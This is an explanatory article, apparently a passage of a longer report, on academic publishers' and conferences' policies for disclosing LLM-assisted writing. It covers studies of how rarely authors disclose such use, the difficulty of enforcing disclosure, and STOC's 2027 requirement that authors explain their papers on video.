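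The check doesn't show how many of the other authors broke a rule. arXiv requires authors to report significant use of generative AI for text, but lets them judge what is significant by the standards of their subject. Liang and colleagues suggest that disclosure policies may still have been unclear, or that authors may have had reasons to hide their use. They didn't ask the authors, so they can't tell which reason mattered more.

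### From bans to declarations

In 2023 the machine learning conference ICML prohibited LLM-generated text unless it was part of a paper's experiments, and *Science* prohibited LLM-generated text, images and graphics. *Science* dropped its ban on text that November. According to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023), authors could use AI as a writing aid if they noted it in the cover letter and the acknowledgments and disclosed the tool, its version and the full prompt. The editors said they had started with a strict rule while they waited to see which uses scientists would accept.

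FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, still banned LLM-generated text for its 2026 meeting. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) replaced the ban with a rule that allows such text if authors disclose substantive uses, including generating ideas.

Glynn (2024), in *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, describes two principles that publishers widely adopted soon after ChatGPT's release. An AI system can't be an author, because it can't take responsibility for the text, and authors must declare any use of AI in the writing. Publishers have not agreed on what counts as use. The STM Association's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025) gives publishers a common list of uses but lets each publisher decide which ones authors must declare.

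The policies differ most clearly on language polishing. The table draws on Springer Nature's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*, Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals*, and *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors*, a notice from the editors of a political science journal (Reiter and Berinsky, 2026). It also includes arXiv and the 2027 rules of AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, and of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

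| Publisher or venue | What authors must declare | Does polishing count? |
|---|---|---|
| Springer Nature | Generative AI used in the research or the manuscript | Yes, including AI-assisted copy editing |
| Elsevier | AI tools used to prepare the manuscript | Only if the tool makes substantive changes to sentence structure or organization |
| *American Journal of Political Science* | Any AI tool used in the research or the manuscript | Yes |
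| arXiv | Significant use of generative AI for text | Not specified |
| AISTATS 2027 | How they used generative AI, or that they didn't use it | Yes |
| STOC 2027 | Substantive use of generative AI | No, if the changes are minor |

Authors who submit to both Elsevier and STOC have to keep track of two definitions of what they must disclose. If an author asks an LLM to make a paragraph they wrote clearer, and it reorders the sentences but keeps the same points, Elsevier would probably require a declaration. STOC might not, because it exempts minor improvements to the clarity of authors' own text.

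Springer Nature, which publishes the Nature portfolio, has also changed its rules. Under an earlier policy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, authors did not need to declare AI-assisted copy editing, but now they should. The current rules are still a little ambiguous. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) sorts AI uses into green, amber and red. Polishing language is green, a category for which disclosure is recommended but not clearly required. Extensive copy editing is amber and requires disclosure. Unclear rules, one of the Stanford team's two explanations, could therefore still be discouraging disclosure in 2026.

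Elsevier updated its policy in August 2026. According to Zhang's *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (2026), authors must name any AI tool they used, say why they used it and confirm that they reviewed the result. They must also declare translation by AI. They don't have to mark which sentences the tool changed, so even perfect compliance wouldn't give researchers the records they need to calibrate α.

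### Do the policies make a difference?

The largest study of these policies found no sign that they slowed the spread of AI-assisted writing. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 journals, all from the top quarter of their subjects by citation impact, and 5.2 million papers that these journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, about 70% of the journals had a policy on authors' use of AI:

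| Policy | Journals |
|---|---|
| Authors may use AI but must disclose it | 3,556 |
| No policy found | 1,529 |
| Authors may not use AI | 27 |
| Authors may use AI without disclosing it | 2 |

By October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, most of which had previously had no policy.

He and Bu estimated the proportion of AI content with the same kind of statistical method as the Stanford team. This proportion rose both in journals with a policy and in those without one, and the monthly growth rates did not differ significantly. Three other ways of measuring AI use gave the same result.

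This result is weaker than the study's title suggests. Nearly all the policies allow AI-assisted writing, so there was little reason to expect them to reduce it. Only 27 journals banned it, too few for He and Bu to test separately. They also didn't know when each journal had introduced its policy, so they couldn't compare the same journal before and after. Some of the policies may have been too recent to affect papers already in the publication process.

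Most of the policies are meant to get authors to disclose their use of AI, but disclosure is rare. Among 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text He and Bu could search, only 76, or 0.1%, disclosed using AI for writing assistance. In early 2023 the rate was 0.01%. By the first three months of 2025 it had reached 0.43%, but the estimated proportion of AI content was then about 40 times as high.

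He and Bu interpret the ratio as one disclosure for every 40 papers with signs of AI use. If their estimate is a share of text, as in the Stanford study, the share of papers would be higher and the gap between use and disclosure wider. But their count of disclosures may also be too low, because it covers only methods sections and acknowledgments. Elsevier asks for a separate declaration, and some journals collect the information in a cover letter or submission form. An undercount is unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

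They suggest that policies may be encouraging some authors to disclose AI use, because disclosure is rising and two-thirds of the disclosures appeared in journals with a policy. But about 70% of the journals had a policy. If those journals also published about 70% of the papers, we would expect them to have roughly that share of the disclosures even if the policies had no effect.

He and Bu suggest that authors may also fear harsher reviews or doubts about their originality if they disclose AI use. That fear is reasonable, since some of the reviewers whom Lepp and Smith interviewed admitted that LLM wording lowered their trust in a paper. Authors who disclose take that risk, though they would probably never be questioned if they stayed silent.

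### What happens when undeclared use comes to light?

Authors usually don't disclose their use of AI, at least in the cases Glynn collected for the Academ-AI database. Glynn searched Google Scholar for phrases typical of chatbots, such as "as an AI language model", added cases from a list kept by the website Retraction Watch, and checked each one by hand. The first 500 cases are 449 journal articles and 51 conference papers. Almost half refer to the model's last update or the cutoff date of its training data, and another 58 contain the phrase "regenerate response".

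Major publishers published 104 of the 500 papers, all under rules that required authors to declare AI use. Only 15 of the 500 had received any correction. Journals retracted six, formally corrected five and altered five without a notice, and one paper was both formally corrected and altered without a notice. Only one of the five formal corrections brought the paper into line with the journal's policy. In another case, the journal published an erratum that declared the AI use but left the chatbot's text in the article.

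The leftover phrase "regenerate response" in the reference list of one *PLOS ONE* paper led the editors to check the other references, and 18 of the 76 appeared not to exist. If the authors had deleted the phrase, the editors might not have noticed the problem.

Glynn also found that the journals in the database had higher citation scores than other journals, and considers this paradoxical because they should have the resources to catch such errors. But they published more papers, with a median of 363 in 2023 compared with 42 for journals not in the database, so they had many more chances to appear in it.

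### Why is enforcement hard?

To enforce a disclosure rule, an editor needs evidence about a particular paper, which the Stanford method can't provide.

Detectors can assess individual papers, but some have wrongly flagged people writing in a second language, and even a correct result wouldn't prove that an author broke a rule. In Wang's article, Gray points out that detection tools can't tell whether an LLM wrote a text or only corrected its grammar, because both leave similar features. Elsevier requires authors to declare text written by an LLM, but not grammar corrections. Even the detectors that Huang and colleagues trained to make this distinction often missed light polishing.

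Records of the writing process would be better evidence. Elsevier advises authors to save their prompts, outputs and drafts, and editors may ask to see them. These records could clear a wrongly accused author, but someone who meant to hide LLM use has little reason to keep them.

arXiv has taken a different approach and punishes unchecked output rather than undeclared use. In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what an LLM produced. Such evidence includes fabricated references and leftover instructions, such as a note to fill in a table with real numbers. This avoids the question of how much the LLM wrote, because a reference to a nonexistent paper is an error in any case.

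The number of cases still makes the ban hard to enforce. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, notes that thousands of arXiv manuscripts a year may contain fabricated references. Staff would have to judge each case and handle appeals. If they pursue only a few, the risk of punishment may be too low to change behavior. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomes the ban because science already has many rules and few ways to enforce them.

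arXiv uses an algorithm to find suspect papers and also accepts complaints from readers. Steinn Sigurðsson, its scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that such tools have a short useful life, because AI improves and authors adapt. They don't remove the need for staff either. Phelan (2026), in *First Editorial of 2026*, quotes Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, who found that using AI to check papers takes "more human effort, not less", because people have to assess the results.

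### Should authors have to disclose everything?

The case for full disclosure is that readers need to know how a text was produced to judge it properly. An LLM can state false information fluently, so readers may want to check its work more closely. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences urgently need to require detailed disclosures, and that researchers should treat them as part of the research rather than a chore. Kretschmer begins the essay with an example, disclosing the use of GPT-5.6 Sol to find and check facts, recall forgotten words and help with the bibliography, but not to write any of the text.

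Glynn compares AI use to conflicts of interest. Researchers once treated a competing interest as a reason to disqualify someone, but now they mostly disclose and manage such interests. Glynn argues that disclosure became normal because hiding them had serious consequences, and that journals should therefore punish undeclared AI use whenever they can detect it. Some authors would then disclose just in case. Journals have issued few corrections so far, so authors have little such incentive to disclose.

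Under most policies, if a paper has no statement on AI use, readers can't tell whether the authors used no AI, used it in an exempt way or concealed it. AISTATS avoids this problem by requiring a statement in every paper, even if the authors used no AI. A missing statement is therefore easy to spot, and authors who want to hide AI use have to lie explicitly.

The argument for exempting language editing is that it doesn't change who did the research. Readers learn little from a declaration that an LLM corrected the grammar, especially now that most biomedical papers show signs of LLM assistance. The declaration may also harm the author if reviewers are prejudiced against AI. This would most harm people who write in a second language, because they have the most to gain from such help.

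It is hard to define where editing ends. Many authors would call it editing when an LLM restructures an abstract without changing the ideas, but the Stanford method counts about half of such text as LLM-modified. An exemption for spelling and grammar is fairly easy to apply, but one for "clarity" could cover much of what the study measured.

### Testing whether authors understand their papers

STOC requires disclosure of substantive AI use, but its new rules focus on whether authors understand what they submit. AI has made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems, and the people who submit them may not know the field. The concerns in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* are too many submissions, more mediocre papers, and speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results.

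For the 2027 meeting, each author may appear on at most five submissions. The papers are public and carry the authors' names, so that authors have to take responsibility for their work. Because the papers are public, reviewers can also use LLMs without breaching confidentiality.

Authors must also submit a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the problem, the main ideas of the proofs and the difficulties they overcame. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides and editing, but a listed author must give the talk and appear on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

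This approach doesn't depend on detecting AI text or on authors' honesty about their tools. Heavy LLM use isn't a problem if the author can explain the proof, but an author who doesn't understand it will struggle to hide that for 20 minutes. Lena Holzwarth, who led the PMC study, cautions in Wang's article that working out ideas and putting them into words is an essential part of research, which authors give up when they leave all the writing to an LLM.

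The test has drawbacks. Authors whom LLMs help most may find a talk in English harder than a paper, and reviewers could mistake awkward delivery for poor understanding. Reviewers also can't ask follow-up questions during a prepared video, so an author could rehearse an explanation that an LLM wrote. The videos also take time to watch. STOC received 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. Watching every video once would take 555 to 830 hours, or roughly six to eight hours for each of the 99 program committee members.

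The limit of five papers did not keep submissions within the 1,200 to 1,600 the organizers had thought reasonable to expect, though there might have been more without it. Such a limit affects only the most prolific authors and doesn't address growth in the number of authors. To address that growth, ICLR's 2027 meeting allows only one paper from each person who has never published at a major AI conference, and 20 from each of the others. Even so, the STOC organizers put ICLR's submissions at 60,000, three times as many as the year before.

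STOC calls its policies experiments and plans to keep those that work. It will notify authors of its decisions on 1 February 2027.
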